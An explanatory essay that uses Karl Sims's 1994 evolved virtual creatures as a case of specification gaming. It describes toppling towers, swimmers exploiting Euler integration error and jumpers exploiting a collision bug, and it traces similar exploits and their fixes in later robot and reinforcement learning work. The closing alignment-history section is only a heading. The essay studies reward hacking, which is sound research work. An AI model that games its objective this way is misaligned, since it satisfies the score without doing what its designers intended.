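# Karl Sims's evolved virtual creatures as an example of specification gaming

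## What Sims built in 1994 and what he rewarded

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them on how fast they moved over land. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that got a high speed score just by falling over. The story appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' own accounts that Sims co-authored.

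The toppling creature has since become a stock example of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. This definition follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The post uses "specification" for the simulated environment as well as the score, so a creature that gains speed from an error in the simulated physics is gaming the specification just as much as the toppling creature is.

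Reward hacking is closely related to specification gaming. In its narrower sense, it means specification gaming by a system trained on a reward signal, a number that the system receives as it acts and learns to increase. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term roughly this way, for training runs in which a model settles on unintended solutions that earn high reward. Others use it more broadly. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the two terms as synonyms in *AI Finds A Way*. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some writers keep "reward hacking" for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a score. Sims's creatures fall outside the narrower sense because no creature ever received its score or changed in response to it; the score only determined which creatures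 had offspring.

Sims used a genetic algorithm, which automatically scores a population of candidates with a fitness function, keeps the best, and varies and recombines them to make the next generation. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where the breeder mates the fastest animals. But a breeder can refuse to breed from an animal that looks strange, whereas Sims's program compared only scores.

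Sims had a practical reason to work this way. He had studied life sciences at MIT and was artist in residence at Thinking Machines, a company that made massively parallel computers. He says in an interview, *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology* (Bauman, 2025), that his job was to show off the machine with simulations and graphics. Animators at the time could set the position of every limb by hand, which gave them full control but made it hard to get motion that looked physically right. If they simulated forces instead, the motion looked right, but they struggled to get the behaviour they wanted and needed a new control program for each new body. *Evolving virtual creatures*, his paper for the 1994 SIGGRAPH graphics conference, proposed using a genetic algorithm to find both the body and its controller, so that the user had to supply only the measure of success.

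Sims wrote that the user of such methods "sacrifices some control", especially when a procedure computes the fitness instead of a person judging it. He thought the gain in automatic complexity often made up for the loss. He also thought users kept a higher level of influence by choosing the fitness criteria, but this means they must express nearly all of their intention in one formula.

### The genotype, the body and the controller

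Earlier researchers had designed the bodies of two-dimensional stick figures themselves and evolved only the controllers. Sims evolved three-dimensional bodies along with their controllers, so his search could change a creature's shape, for example from a low crawler to a tall tower.

Each creature began as a genotype, the coded instructions from which the program built the creature's body and controller (the phenotype). The genotype was a directed graph, a set of nodes with one-way connections between them. Each node described one rigid rectangular block, including its dimensions, the type of joint that attached it to its parent block, and the limits of the joint's movement. Sims allowed seven joint types, from fully rigid to ball-and-socket. Each connection specified where on the parent's surface the next block went, at what angle and scale, and whether to mirror it.

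The program grew a body by starting at a root node and following the connections, adding a block at each step. A node could connect to itself, up to a set number of repeats, so a single node could produce a long, snakelike chain of segments. If a body node had two connections to the same leg node, the creature got two copies of the leg, and mirroring one of them made the pair symmetrical. A small graph could therefore produce an orderly body, and one mutation in the leg node changed every leg grown from it.

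The controller, which Sims called a brain, had three kinds of component:

- Sensors measured the angle of each joint, contact on each face of each block, and, when Sims enabled it, the direction of a light source. A contact sensor output 1.0 when touched and -1.0 otherwise, and the value was the same whether the block had touched the ground or another part of the same creature.
- Neurons took up to three inputs, multiplied them by weights and applied a function. Sims offered 23 functions, among them sums, thresholds, sines, memory units and oscillators that produced a rhythm even from constant input. He remarked that the result looked more like a dataflow program than a typical neural network.
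- Effectors turned a signal into a force or torque at a joint. Sims capped each effector's strength in proportion to the largest cross-section of the blocks it joined. Mass grows with volume and strength only with area, so large creatures were weak for their weight, as large animals are.

Most of this circuitry sat inside the body nodes of the genotype. When the program copied a limb, it also copied the limb's local controller. One evolved swimmer had four similar flippers, each with a copy of the same small circuit. Neighbouring parts could exchange signals, and a separate group of neurons, which belonged to no particular part, could coordinate the whole body.

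The genotype set the weights, so a creature did not learn during its life. Some of its neurons could, however, hold a memory of recent signals. Sims told Bauman that he was "using genetic algorithms to create neural nets rather than the other way around".

### One generation

A run started with about 300 genotypes, usually random graphs. Sims used no hand-designed starting creatures for his published results. The program grew each genotype into a creature and gave zero fitness to any with too many parts, or with parts that stayed stuck inside one another. It then simulated each remaining creature for perhaps ten seconds of virtual time, using a physics engine (a program that computes how simulated bodies move, collide and slide). To save computing, Sims cut a test short if the creature was not moving, or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation.

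When the scores were in, the top fifth survived. With a population of 300 that meant 60 survivors and 240 empty places. The survivors' offspring filled the places, and each survivor's share was proportional to its fitness. The program chose a method of reproduction at random for each child:

- 40% of the time it copied one parent and mutated the copy.
- 30% of the time it used crossover. It lined up the nodes of two parents in rows, copied from the first parent up to a random point, and then switched to the second.
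- 30% of the time it used grafting, redirecting a connection in one parent's graph to a node in the other's, so that a piece of the second creature grew on the first.

Mutation could resize a block, change a joint, adjust a neuron's weight, add a node, or add or remove connections between blocks. Small numerical changes were more likely than large ones. Sims scaled mutation rates to the size of the graph so that even a tiny genotype would undergo at least one change on average. Children of two parents could also mutate, at a lower rate.

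Sims ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations. A 100-generation run took about three hours on a Connection Machine CM-5 with 32 processors, one of which handled selection and breeding while the others simulated creatures. In a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, Sims calls the Connection Machine a "refrigerator-sized GPU" and puts the price of the one he used at a million dollars. Taylor and Massey rebuilt the system in 1999 and early 2000 and report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that they completed runs of the same size in four to eight hours on a single mid-range PC.

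A run of 100 generations, with 240 new creatures in each, produces roughly 24,000 creatures, and watching every ten-second test would take about 67 hours. Sims considered scoring creatures by eye but concluded that it would demand too much patience, so he looked at the most successful ones once a run had finished. Until then, the fitness function alone determined which creatures survived, and a creature needed only to outscore its contemporaries. In the first generations, most of the population was random and barely moved, so almost any trick was enough to survive.

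### The four measures and what each left out

For swimming, Sims turned gravity off and added a viscous resistance that opposed each moving surface. He scored creatures on speed, computed as the distance the centre of mass travelled per unit of time. To favour sustained swimming in a line, he used the maximum distance from the starting point, so that a creature going round in circles gained little, and gave extra weight to velocity in the final phase of the test, so that a creature that kept moving would beat one that pushed off once and drifted. The score still measured only the displacement of the centre of mass over ten seconds, which Taylor and Massey found creatures could achieve without sustained swimming. With a plain distance measure, their runs often filled up with swimmers that gave one push and coasted to a halt. Weighting late velocity as Sims did helped somewhat, but populations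 still got stuck on one-push bodies fairly often. Other creatures started out folded and then opened up in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any swimming.

Walking had the loosest definition, covering any form of locomotion on land. Sims turned gravity on, removed the water resistance, added a ground plane with friction, and scored speed while ignoring its vertical component. Lehman and colleagues describe the measure as average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for a creature that drove itself along with its own joints, but horizontal speed doesn't distinguish that from other sources of motion. A body that starts out tall has potential energy before any effector has done any work, and the toppling towers turned that energy into horizontal speed by falling.

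Sims scored jumping by the maximum height above the ground reached by the creature's lowest part. Tall creatures gained no advantage from their height, because every block had to leave the ground for a creature to score. But the maximum depended on a single instant, and the score didn't take into account what had thrown the creature into the air. Sims wanted a leap powered by simulated muscle, but a launch caused by an error in the collision code could score just as well. He also described an alternative, the average height of the lowest part over the whole test, which favours time spent off the ground over one high peak.

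The last measure was for following a light. Sims switched on the light sensors, ran several trials with the source in different places, and averaged the speeds at which the creature moved towards it. He wanted creatures that would turn to the light wherever it was, but a creature could get a respectable average by doing very well from some directions and badly from others. Sims reported such creatures, which followed the light some of the time but failed to turn towards it at certain relative positions. Here too the average he rewarded differed from the behaviour he wanted, though the result was milder and nobody would call it cheating.

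Sims also bred creatures to compete in pairs for control of a cube, with a score that depended on the opponent as well.

### What the method produced

Most of the creatures Sims published did what he hoped for. The swimming runs produced many simple paddlers and tail-waggers, creatures that rowed with two symmetrical flippers or a whole row of them, and water snakes with many segments that moved in a sine wave. On land, some creatures pushed or pulled themselves forward like inchworms, some crawled or walked on one or more leg-like limbs, and others hopped by raising and lowering arm-like structures. Jumping produced less variety. Some of the creatures selected for following a light evolved steering fins that turned them towards it. Sims also moved a water snake onto land and evolved it further until it crawled.

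A few of the successful walkers moved so oddly that they raise a question about the definition of specification gaming. Some crept forward by wagging an appendage in the air and rocking back and forth in just the right way. Rocking and falling over both counted as locomotion by Sims's measure, and both scored well on speed. He kept the creatures that rocked and took steps against those that fell because of what he wanted, not how they scored. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, and they know of no objective way to sort them.

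Sims also selected the published creatures from the winners of many separate evolutions, which he ran because a population of interbreeding creatures tended to converge on one design. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), the page for his four-minute film of them, also describes the cast as the product of many independent simulations. In a few cases he used creatures from one run to seed another. He doesn't report how many runs failed, so the success rate is unknown. The successes did not depend on his particular code, however. Taylor and Massey used a commercial physics engine, rounded blocks and a different kind of joint actuator, and they also got many snake-like swimmers, some that spiralled through the water like corkscrews, and a smaller number of crawlers.

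## How the creatures cheated and how Sims stopped them

Sims's first attempts to evolve movement on land produced the toppling towers, according to Lehman and colleagues, and he got crawling and hopping walkers only after he changed the test. Some early swimmers and jumpers also cheated. Sims laid out the arena for the cube contest in a way that discouraged falling.

The toppling creatures obeyed the simulated laws of motion, so Sims stopped them by changing how each test began. The swimmers and jumpers gained speed or height from errors in the physics engine, which he had to repair. The page for Sims's film points to a video with "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating.

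### Toppling

Sims addressed this problem in one sentence in 1994, writing that on land it can be necessary to prevent creatures from reaching high velocities "by simply falling over". Lehman and colleagues add that some creatures somersaulted, which kept them moving after they hit the ground.

An idealised example shows how much speed a creature could gain by falling (the numbers are illustrative, not Sims's data). A uniform rod 10 m high stands on end, with friction holding its foot in place. Its centre of mass starts 5 m above the foot and ends 5 m to the side of it when the rod lies flat. Over a ten-second test, the centre of mass averages 0.5 m/s horizontally without any muscles or controller.

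A rod of height h moves its centre of mass by h/2, so doubling the height doubles the score. Taller rods take longer to fall, but the time grows only with the square root of the height. The 10 m rod takes a little over four seconds to reach the ground if it starts one degree off vertical. A 40 m rod starting at the same angle takes a little under nine, so it still lands before the test ends and scores 2 m/s.

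A rod that falls flat also loses almost all of its energy in the impact. If all the energy from a 5 m drop of its centre of mass went into horizontal motion, the rod would move at nearly 10 m/s. A body that rolls over as it lands keeps some of its speed and travels further than h/2, so selection could still improve on a plain fall, and somersaults were one result.

Height was a disadvantage for creatures that walked, because one that doubled in every dimension would have muscles four times as strong but weigh eight times as much. A creature that moved by falling over needed no strength, and it could keep its body straight without muscles because one of Sims's joint types was fully rigid.

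Toppling was probably also easier to evolve than walking. A mutation can lengthen a block by changing one number, and each increase in height adds a little speed. Walking requires several joints to move in the right order, and a partial gait may add no speed at all. Lehman and colleagues likewise call tall fallers a simpler discovery than active locomotion.

Sims fixed the problem by adding a settling phase. Before scoring a creature, he ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the height of its centre of mass reached a stable minimum. He then turned on friction and muscle forces and began measuring speed.

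The reason for turning off the muscles is fairly clear, since a limp creature could not hold itself up and save its fall for later. Turning off friction mattered because friction at the foot is the only horizontal force on a rod tipping over on ordinary ground, and without a horizontal force the centre of mass can't move sideways. A lecture demonstration from the University of Maryland (2014) shows this with a long thin rod on an air table, using a puck that lets the bottom end slide freely. Once released, the bottom slides out one way, the top comes down the other way, and the centre of mass drops straight down. The 10 m rod would do the same during the settling phase. Its foot would slide back 5 m, its centre of mass would land directly below where it started, and scoring would begin with the rod flat on the ground and no distance gained.

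Sims could have limited height instead, but that would have ruled out tall walkers as well as tall fallers. The settling phase changed neither the range of possible bodies nor the speed formula. However, a creature with long, loosely jointed legs also collapsed and had to get up before it could walk. This may have favoured the low shufflers and inchworms among the published walkers, though Sims reports no comparison that would test the idea.

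The repair may also have left a way to score by falling. A tower with a broad enough base is stable when upright, because a small tilt raises its centre of mass, so it would stand through the settling phase. Once scoring had begun, it could use a muscle to tip itself over. Sims does not report a walker that did this, but some creatures in the cube contest did something similar.

### Twitching

In the swimming runs, some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. Lehman and colleagues trace this to how Sims's first physics engine computed motion in small time steps, a method called numerical integration. Each step can add an error, and the twitching creatures gained energy from those errors.

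Sims began with Euler's method, the simplest numerical integration method. It treats the velocity and acceleration at the start of each time step as constant throughout the step. *An Introduction to Physically Based Modeling* (Witkin and Baraff, 1997) illustrates the resulting error with a point that should keep moving around a circle. Each Euler step moves the point along a tangent, so it ends on a slightly larger circle and its path spirals outwards. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't eliminate it.

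For a part that swings back and forth, the size of the error is easy to work out. Let x be its displacement from the middle, v its velocity, ω its angular frequency (2π times the number of swings per second) and dt the time step. The acceleration is −ω²x, and Euler's method gives:

new x = x + v·dt

new v = v − ω²x·dt

The energy, per unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Rosen, in *The Failure of Naive Integration*, a set of university course notes, puts the new values into this formula. The terms that contain the product of x and v cancel, and what remains is:

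new E = E × (1 + (ω·dt)²)

The factor is always greater than 1, so the part gains energy at every step. The fraction of its energy that it gains is proportional to the square of its frequency, so a part swinging ten times as fast gains a fraction a hundred times as large.

Sims did not publish the time step of his Euler version. His later system typically took one to five steps per frame of 1/30 second, so the table below applies Euler's method at both ends of that range. The figures are illustrative and leave out water resistance.

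| Swings per second | Time step | Energy gained per step | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/30 s | 1.1% | 1.4 times the start |
| 0.5 | 1/150 s | 0.04% | 1.07 times the start |
| 5 | 1/30 s | 110% | over 4 billion times the start |
| 5 | 1/150 s | 4.4% | about 630 times the start |

Lehman and colleagues say that Euler's method worked well for typical motion, and the slow rows suggest why. Rosen says the method has few legitimate uses, one of which is simulating strongly dissipative systems, which should lose energy. Sims's simulated water was such a system. Its drag could plausibly absorb the small amount of surplus energy from a slow paddle, but a fast twitch produced more than it could absorb.

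The twitching parts were probably small for two reasons. A muscle's strength limit depended on the larger of the two blocks it joined, so a tiny block attached to a big one could have a very strong muscle for its weight and swing very fast. Drag also slows small parts more abruptly, because they have more surface for their mass, and Euler's method handles abrupt braking badly. Witkin and Baraff show that if drag should slow an object at a rate k, a time step longer than 1/k makes the object's velocity overshoot zero and reverse, and a step longer than 2/k makes each reversal bigger than the last. With a step that long, drag would add energy to a small flipper instead of removing it. Lehman and colleagues do not say which effect the swimmers relied on, and it may have been both.

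By the time he published, Sims was using a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method. Lehman and colleagues say only that he patched the exploit, but switching to that method was very probably the patch, or most of it. A fourth-order Runge-Kutta method samples the rate of change four times in each step (once at the start, twice near the middle and once at the end) and takes a weighted average. Halving the step cuts the error of a single Euler step to about a quarter, but cuts that of a single Runge-Kutta step to about 1/32.

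Fehlberg's version makes one more evaluation to estimate the error and adjusts the step to suit. Witkin and Baraff explain the principle with Euler's method, where the program compares one full step with two half steps. If the two results differ by ten times the permitted error, it shortens the step to about a third. A twitching creature's fast motion therefore makes the engine take shorter steps at the moments when the old simulation went wrong.

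The new method still doesn't conserve energy exactly. For the same swinging part, a fourth-order Runge-Kutta step multiplies the energy by 1 − (ω·dt)⁶/72 + (ω·dt)⁸/576. At five swings per second and a step of 1/30 second, the part loses about 1.6% of its energy per step, whereas under Euler's method its energy more than doubled. Harvey Mudd College's *Symplectic Integrators*, another set of course notes, shows the same downward drift in an adaptive Runge-Kutta solver, and stricter error limits shrink the drift without removing it. The direction of the remaining error probably mattered as much as its size, because a swimmer gains nothing from an error that drains its energy, so selection would not favour creatures that trigger it.

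A much smaller change would also have helped. Durham University's *Harmonic motion* describes the Euler-Cromer method, which updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. For a pendulum, the energy errors then cancel over each full swing. This may not have been enough for jointed bodies in water, since a creature might still have exploited the errors within a single swing.

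Sims had good reason to start with a simple method. According to *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, an account of a later project that evolved creatures, he commented that the physics simulation was the hardest part of the code to write and took more than 95% of the computing time. Euler's method needs only one evaluation of the forces per step, but Witkin and Baraff argue that this doesn't save computation overall, because better methods can take much longer steps for the same accuracy.

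### Clapping

The creatures evolved to jump exploited an error in the code for detecting and handling collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own blocks together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare the results to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers". The score depended only on the peak of the jump, so one launch was enough for a high score.

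In the real world, a collision between two parts of the same body can't lift it, because the parts push on each other with equal and opposite forces that cancel for the body as a whole. So either the forces in Sims's simulation failed to cancel, or the collision gave the limbs extra energy that they then used to push off the ground, and it's unclear from the surviving accounts which happened.

This kind of error is common in collisions because a simulated block moves in jumps. Two blocks may be apart at the end of one step and overlap at the end of the next. Many engines then apply a spring force that pushes the blocks apart, and the force is stronger the deeper the overlap. If a fast-moving corner gets deep inside another block within a single step, the spring starts out heavily compressed, although nothing has done the work of compressing it. The creature gains the stored energy when the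 spring expands.

Sims's published engine has several features that limit this:

- When a step produced a new overlap deeper than a set tolerance, the engine went back and took a shorter step.
- It used springs only for slow contacts. For fast collisions it applied an instantaneous impulse, a sudden change of velocity that doesn't depend on how deep the overlap is.
- Blocks joined to each other were allowed to overlap near the joint, and for these pairs the engine clipped the smaller block's shape halfway back from the joint before testing for a collision. The limb could then swing freely until its far end made contact.

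Sims doesn't say which of these, if any, he added because of the clapping jumpers. Before each test, he also pushed apart any blocks that overlapped when the creature was first built. Otherwise, a creature could have started its test with compressed springs already inside it and jumped without using its muscles.

### The contest for the cube

In his competition experiments, Sims put two creatures on opposite sides of a cube and gave them eight simulated seconds to get control of it. The score depended on d1 and d2, the final distances from the centre of the cube to the nearest point on each creature. The first creature's fitness was:

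f1 = 1 + (d2 − d1)/(d1 + d2)

The second creature's fitness used the same formula with d1 and d2 swapped. If the first creature finished 1 m from the centre of the cube and the second 3 m away, the first scored 1 + 2/4 = 1.5 and the second scored 0.5. A creature could raise its score by getting closer or by keeping its opponent away. When both touched the cube, Sims reduced the distance used to score a creature that reached round to the far side, which favoured the one that surrounded the cube more.

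This score gave tall creatures another way to benefit from falling. Only a creature's nearest point to the cube counted, so a tower that stood within its own height of the cube could drop its top onto it. Two creatures that never got any closer to the cube would tie at 1.0 each, and Sims reports that some populations took many generations to reach it. Against such opponents, one fall toward the cube would have won easily.

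As precautions, Sims placed each creature behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, and wedged it in until it touched both the plane and the ground. Taller creatures therefore had to start further back. If the plane sloped at 45 degrees (an illustrative figure), a thin upright rod would start exactly its own height back from the plane's lower edge, and when it fell forward its tip would just reach that edge, however tall it was. With a steeper plane, being taller would still give some advantage.

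As the other precaution, Sims let gravity act on each creature until it reached a stable minimum, and only then put it in its starting zone. Any sideways movement during the collapse therefore made no difference.

Sims claimed only that these measures helped, and some of the published creatures still reached out while falling forward and landed on top of the cube. He lists them without complaint alongside others that crawled, rolled or walked to it. Since they had already settled, their muscles must have helped cause the fall, either by lifting the body or by pushing it off balance. It is hard to say whether this counts as cheating. Sims called toppling onto the cube "inelegant", which is a judgement of taste, and he objected mainly to strategies that used only potential energy.

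Opponents also made it somewhat harder to win by simply falling on the cube. Some creatures pushed their rival away or moved the cube and followed it. The most successful group batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other, and the overall winner was the creature that did this fastest. A creature that always falls on the same spot does badly once the cube has been moved. A fixed measure like walking speed doesn't discourage tricks in this way, because a trick that works in one generation works just as well in the next. But competition does not protect against errors in the physics engine, since both sides can use them.

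### Sims's warning about bugs

Sims warned in both of his 1994 papers that the simulation had to be reasonably accurate, because any bug that leaked energy, or even a round-off error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

"Inevitably" is probably too strong. Runs lasted at most 100 generations, so a bug that required an elaborate sequence of movements could easily have gone undiscovered. Selection also favours creatures that exploit a bug only if the bug raises their score, which the small energy losses of the Runge-Kutta method do not. But when an error does raise the score and a few mutations are enough to trigger it, thousands of trials per run make its discovery very likely. Neither twitching nor clapping corners together seems to need much coordination.

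Sims said that letting creatures find the bugs was a "lazy and often amusing" way to debug a physics engine, but not necessarily the most practical. He could tell from a strange winner that something was wrong, but not where in the code to look. He saw the winners only at the end of a run, and by then a cheat could have taken over the whole population, leaving him little choice but to fix the code and start again.

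## Similar cheats in later experiments, 2001 to 2026

Similar cheats appeared when other researchers wrote their own programs, which suggests that quirks of Sims's code were not the cause. Creatures kept scoring by falling over in experiments with different physics engines, bodies and search methods. Errors in the simulated physics also kept causing problems, although the details varied between engines.

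### Rebuilding Sims's system

In Taylor and Massey's version, some creatures evolved movements so violent that the commercial physics engine, MathEngine, couldn't resolve the forces in its 0.05-second time steps, which were longer than Sims's. The part of the engine that holds joints together then failed to find a solution, the engine computed wrong velocities, and the creatures' parts flew off in random directions.

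Taylor and Massey don't say that any creature won by exploding, so the explosions may have been more of a nuisance than an exploit. But selection for speed favours forceful movement, which an engine with a fixed time step simulates least accurately. A population can therefore evolve towards movements that the engine simulates badly, even if the resulting failures don't improve fitness.

As a safeguard, they counted the warnings MathEngine issued for each creature and stopped the test if there were too many, or if the creature's parts moved implausibly fast. A later version of MathEngine was much more stable. Even so, after working with it and a rival engine, Havok, they expected that any evolutionary system would need such checks. Thomas Ray, who also used MathEngine but chose the parents by eye, liked some of the glitches. He deliberately bred creatures whose parts flew away and came back,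 and rejected only those that never recovered.

Some creatures gained distance by unfolding, so Taylor and Massey also tried scoring each creature by how far its least-moved body part had travelled. This should work against a simple topple too, since a tower that pivots on its foot leaves the foot where it was. They were uneasy about refining the score much further because they had wanted to give the program only a high-level description of the behaviour and let it do the rest.

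More than a decade after Sims's papers, Miconi and Channon described another replication in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, with simpler neurons and no built-in oscillators. They scored the distance a creature travelled in one direction, but started measuring only after an eighth of the trial to penalise "trivial, inelegant behaviours", such as falling down and scoring by sheer length. They don't say whether they had seen this behaviour or only expected it.

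Unlike Sims's settling phase, this delay left the muscles switched on, so a creature could in principle stand still until scoring began and then fall. It would have gained little, because 87.5 of the trial's 100 simulated seconds were scored. In that time, a creature walking at a modest 0.5 m/s would cover about 44 m, while a falling 10 m rod would move its centre of mass by 5 m. In Sims's ten-second tests, both would have moved 5 m.

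Fourteen of the 15 runs produced effective locomotion, though one of these made progress only very late. Miconi and Channon describe no exploits of the physics engine. Some of their creatures jumped forward by oscillating their joints very quickly, a little like Sims's twitching swimmers. Miconi and Channon attribute the jumping to good use of momentum. They're probably right, but they don't report a check on the creatures' energy that would settle it.

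### Krčah's jumpers

Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague bred creatures to jump. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored each creature by the maximum height of its centre of gravity. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. Assuming uniform bodies, a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm lifts its centre of gravity to 14.5 cm. A motionless 30 cm tower scores higher because its centre of gravity is already at 15 cm. Krčah's first attempt to fix this problem opened a new loophole.

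Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start. A motionless tower now gained nothing, because its bottom block never rose. Some very tall creatures then scored nearly ten times as well as before, but when Krčah watched them, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot into the air as it turned over.

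Sims had also scored jumping by the lowest part of the body, but with a small difference:

- Sims's score was the maximum, over the test, of the height of whichever part was lowest at that moment.
- Krčah's was the maximum, over the test, of the height of the block that was lowest at the start.

A creature that stays upright gets the same score under Sims's measure and Krčah's. When the pole turns over, its head becomes the lowest part, so Sims's score stays near zero while Krčah's rises to roughly the length of the pole. The repair stopped rewarding creatures just for standing tall, but a tall creature could still score by turning upside down, and a longer pole still earned more. Sims's settling phase would probably have prevented this too, because the pole would have fallen flat before scoring began.

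### Soft robots that bounced off the floor

In 2013, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step according to the number of cells, using short steps for large robots, which it treated as less stable, and long steps for small ones.

Lehman and colleagues describe how robots evolved to exploit this. The robots shrank to a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine pushed the cells back out, adding energy that no muscle had produced, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

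A simple spring model shows why the length of the step matters so much. If a cell reaches the ground at speed v just as a step of length dt begins, it can sink by v·dt before the engine reacts. A spring of stiffness k that pushes it out then releases an energy of ½k(v·dt)². Doubling the time step quadruples that energy. (Cheney's engine may have used a different force law.)

Sims's later engine also adjusted its time step, but by estimating the error as the creature moved. Cheney's simulator based its time step only on the size of the robot's body, which was itself under selection. A robot's genotype therefore helped determine how accurately the simulator tested it.

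The team made three repairs:

- They increased the damping on contact with the ground, which absorbs some of the energy from each push.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot, so that none could shrink enough to get the longest steps.
- They adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce how far cells sank into the ground.

Only changing the time step reduces the error itself. The other two make it less rewarding to exploit or harder to reach, which is often enough in practice.

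### Ha's walker and its long legs

In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) let a learning agent change its own body as it learned to move. Each candidate was a list of numbers that included its neural network's weights and its body's dimensions. The program drew 192 candidates at a time from a set of normal distributions and averaged each one's reward over 16 attempts. It then shifted the distributions towards the values that had produced higher rewards, without using parents or crossover.

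In one task, a two-legged robot had to cross uneven ground without falling over. When Ha put no limits on the body, the program usually gave the robot longer rear legs early in training, which let it tumble further and collect more reward. A variant that made extreme dimensions easier to reach produced a very tall walker that finished the course by falling over and landing at the exit.

To prevent this, Ha kept every dimension within 75% of its original value. With that limit, the robot still did better than one with a fixed body, averaging 354 over ten runs against 345. Long legs also remained useful on a harder course with obstacles and pits, where one upper leg grew from 34.0 to 59.3 units, just short of the 59.5 allowed. Long legs were therefore not a cheat in themselves, and the limit worked by keeping them too short to reach the exit in one fall.

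Ha suggests that later researchers may have limited their searches to certain kinds of bodies, such as those made of soft cells, to avoid unrealistic designs. This restriction has not always worked, since Cheney's soft-celled robots still evolved to bounce off the floor.

Ha's case shows that toppling isn't confined to genetic algorithms, but it doesn't take us very far from them. His method scores whole attempts, and he notes its close connection to evolution strategies, a related family of search methods. Two examples from Dharna and colleagues involve reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward:

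- In a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built in the MuJoCo physics engine (2020), the hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle. The ramps went through the wall, and the seekers could no longer use them.
- Batra and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated humanoid to move in as many different ways as possible. Such tests normally end when the torso drops below a set height. With that rule removed, the humanoid fell over immediately and propelled itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

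The ramps are a clear contact exploit. The humanoid is a less clear case, because it kept moving under its own power after it fell, and Batra's team had removed the rule to see what would happen.

### Robot bodies in 2025 and 2026

Toppling reappeared in *Walk the Robot* (2025). Meek, Tallent and colleagues gave a soft robot a fixed body with two legs and eight actuators, and evolved only the 72 numbers in its controller. They scored how far the robot's average position moved along a platform, and many of the early robots fell over in the right direction.

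This body couldn't grow taller, which limited how far a robot could travel by falling, but the search still got stuck on falling. The algorithm made small adjustments to how the robots fell and which cells set off the fall, instead of finding a way to walk. The team then tracked the height of the legs and centre of mass and penalised robots that had fallen. The next robots pushed themselves along with a single actuator, which moved them well but was no use to a team studying how parts of a body coordinate. The team changed the controllers so that the actuators fired more often, and eventually a robot that used three actuators together reached the end of the platform by jumping.

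Papers from 2026 show the safeguards that researchers now use. Debnath and Choudhury (2026), in *PĀŅINI*, generate robots with two to eight legs and score them by how far their centre of mass moves, much as Sims did. Before simulating a robot, they check its mass, its ground clearance and the area of its base, among other things. A minimum base area should make it harder for a narrow tower to pass. Only about 7% of random designs pass, but they found that passing doesn't reliably predict whether a body will make the simulator fail.

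Some teams now have language models propose the bodies. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) describes one such system, which requires every body to be connected, use only permitted cells and have at least one actuator. *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) counts a design as valid if it finishes the simulation without failure and is structurally plausible. These rules are good at removing malformed bodies, but they would do less to prevent toppling, since a tower can be connected, have an actuator and fall over without crashing the simulation.

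A more direct rule ends the test when the robot falls. In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026), an episode can end when the torso drops below a set fraction of its starting height. It also ends if the torso rises above 2 m or three times its starting height, whichever is greater, which would cut short a launch like those of Sims's clapping jumpers. But according to the paper's subtitle, the training protocol changes which morphologies appear optimal. A strict fall rule could penalise a body that moves well close to the ground, just as Sims's settling phase may have penalised long-legged ones.

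Other researchers try to find the errors before they run evolution. For *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), the researchers rebuilt a small wheeled robot in a new simulator and verified each component before using it, because evolution might exploit flaws.

### What depends on the simulator

A better physics engine would have fixed Cheney's floor exploit, but not Ha's toppling walker or Krčah's pole, which did not rely on physics errors. Those two depend on the score and the starting position, so they can recur in any simulator, and researchers have to deal with them by changing the test or limiting the body.

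The physics exploits are much more specific to their simulators. Twitching depended on Euler's method, and Cheney's robots relied on a rule that gave small bodies long time steps. Both tricks might fail in MuJoCo, where the hide-and-seek agents found a different one. All these engines handle collisions step by step, which leaves room for errors at contacts.

It's hard to say how common either kind of cheat is. Lehman and colleagues selected their stories from 90 submissions that researchers sent because something surprising had happened. Uneventful runs like most of Miconi and Channon's don't appear in such collections.

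Creatures can also find shortcuts to a high score that don't involve falling or physics. In *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013) wanted creatures to attack a harmless target and flee from a dangerous one, but some reacted the same way to both. A creature that always attacked perfectly and never fled would score 0.5 out of 1 under a plain average. Lessin and colleagues therefore gave most of the weight to whichever of the two results was worse. With four test directions, their formula would give that creature only 1/9, and it could improve much further only by learning to tell the targets apart.

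## How the story became a standard alignment example, 1999 to 2026

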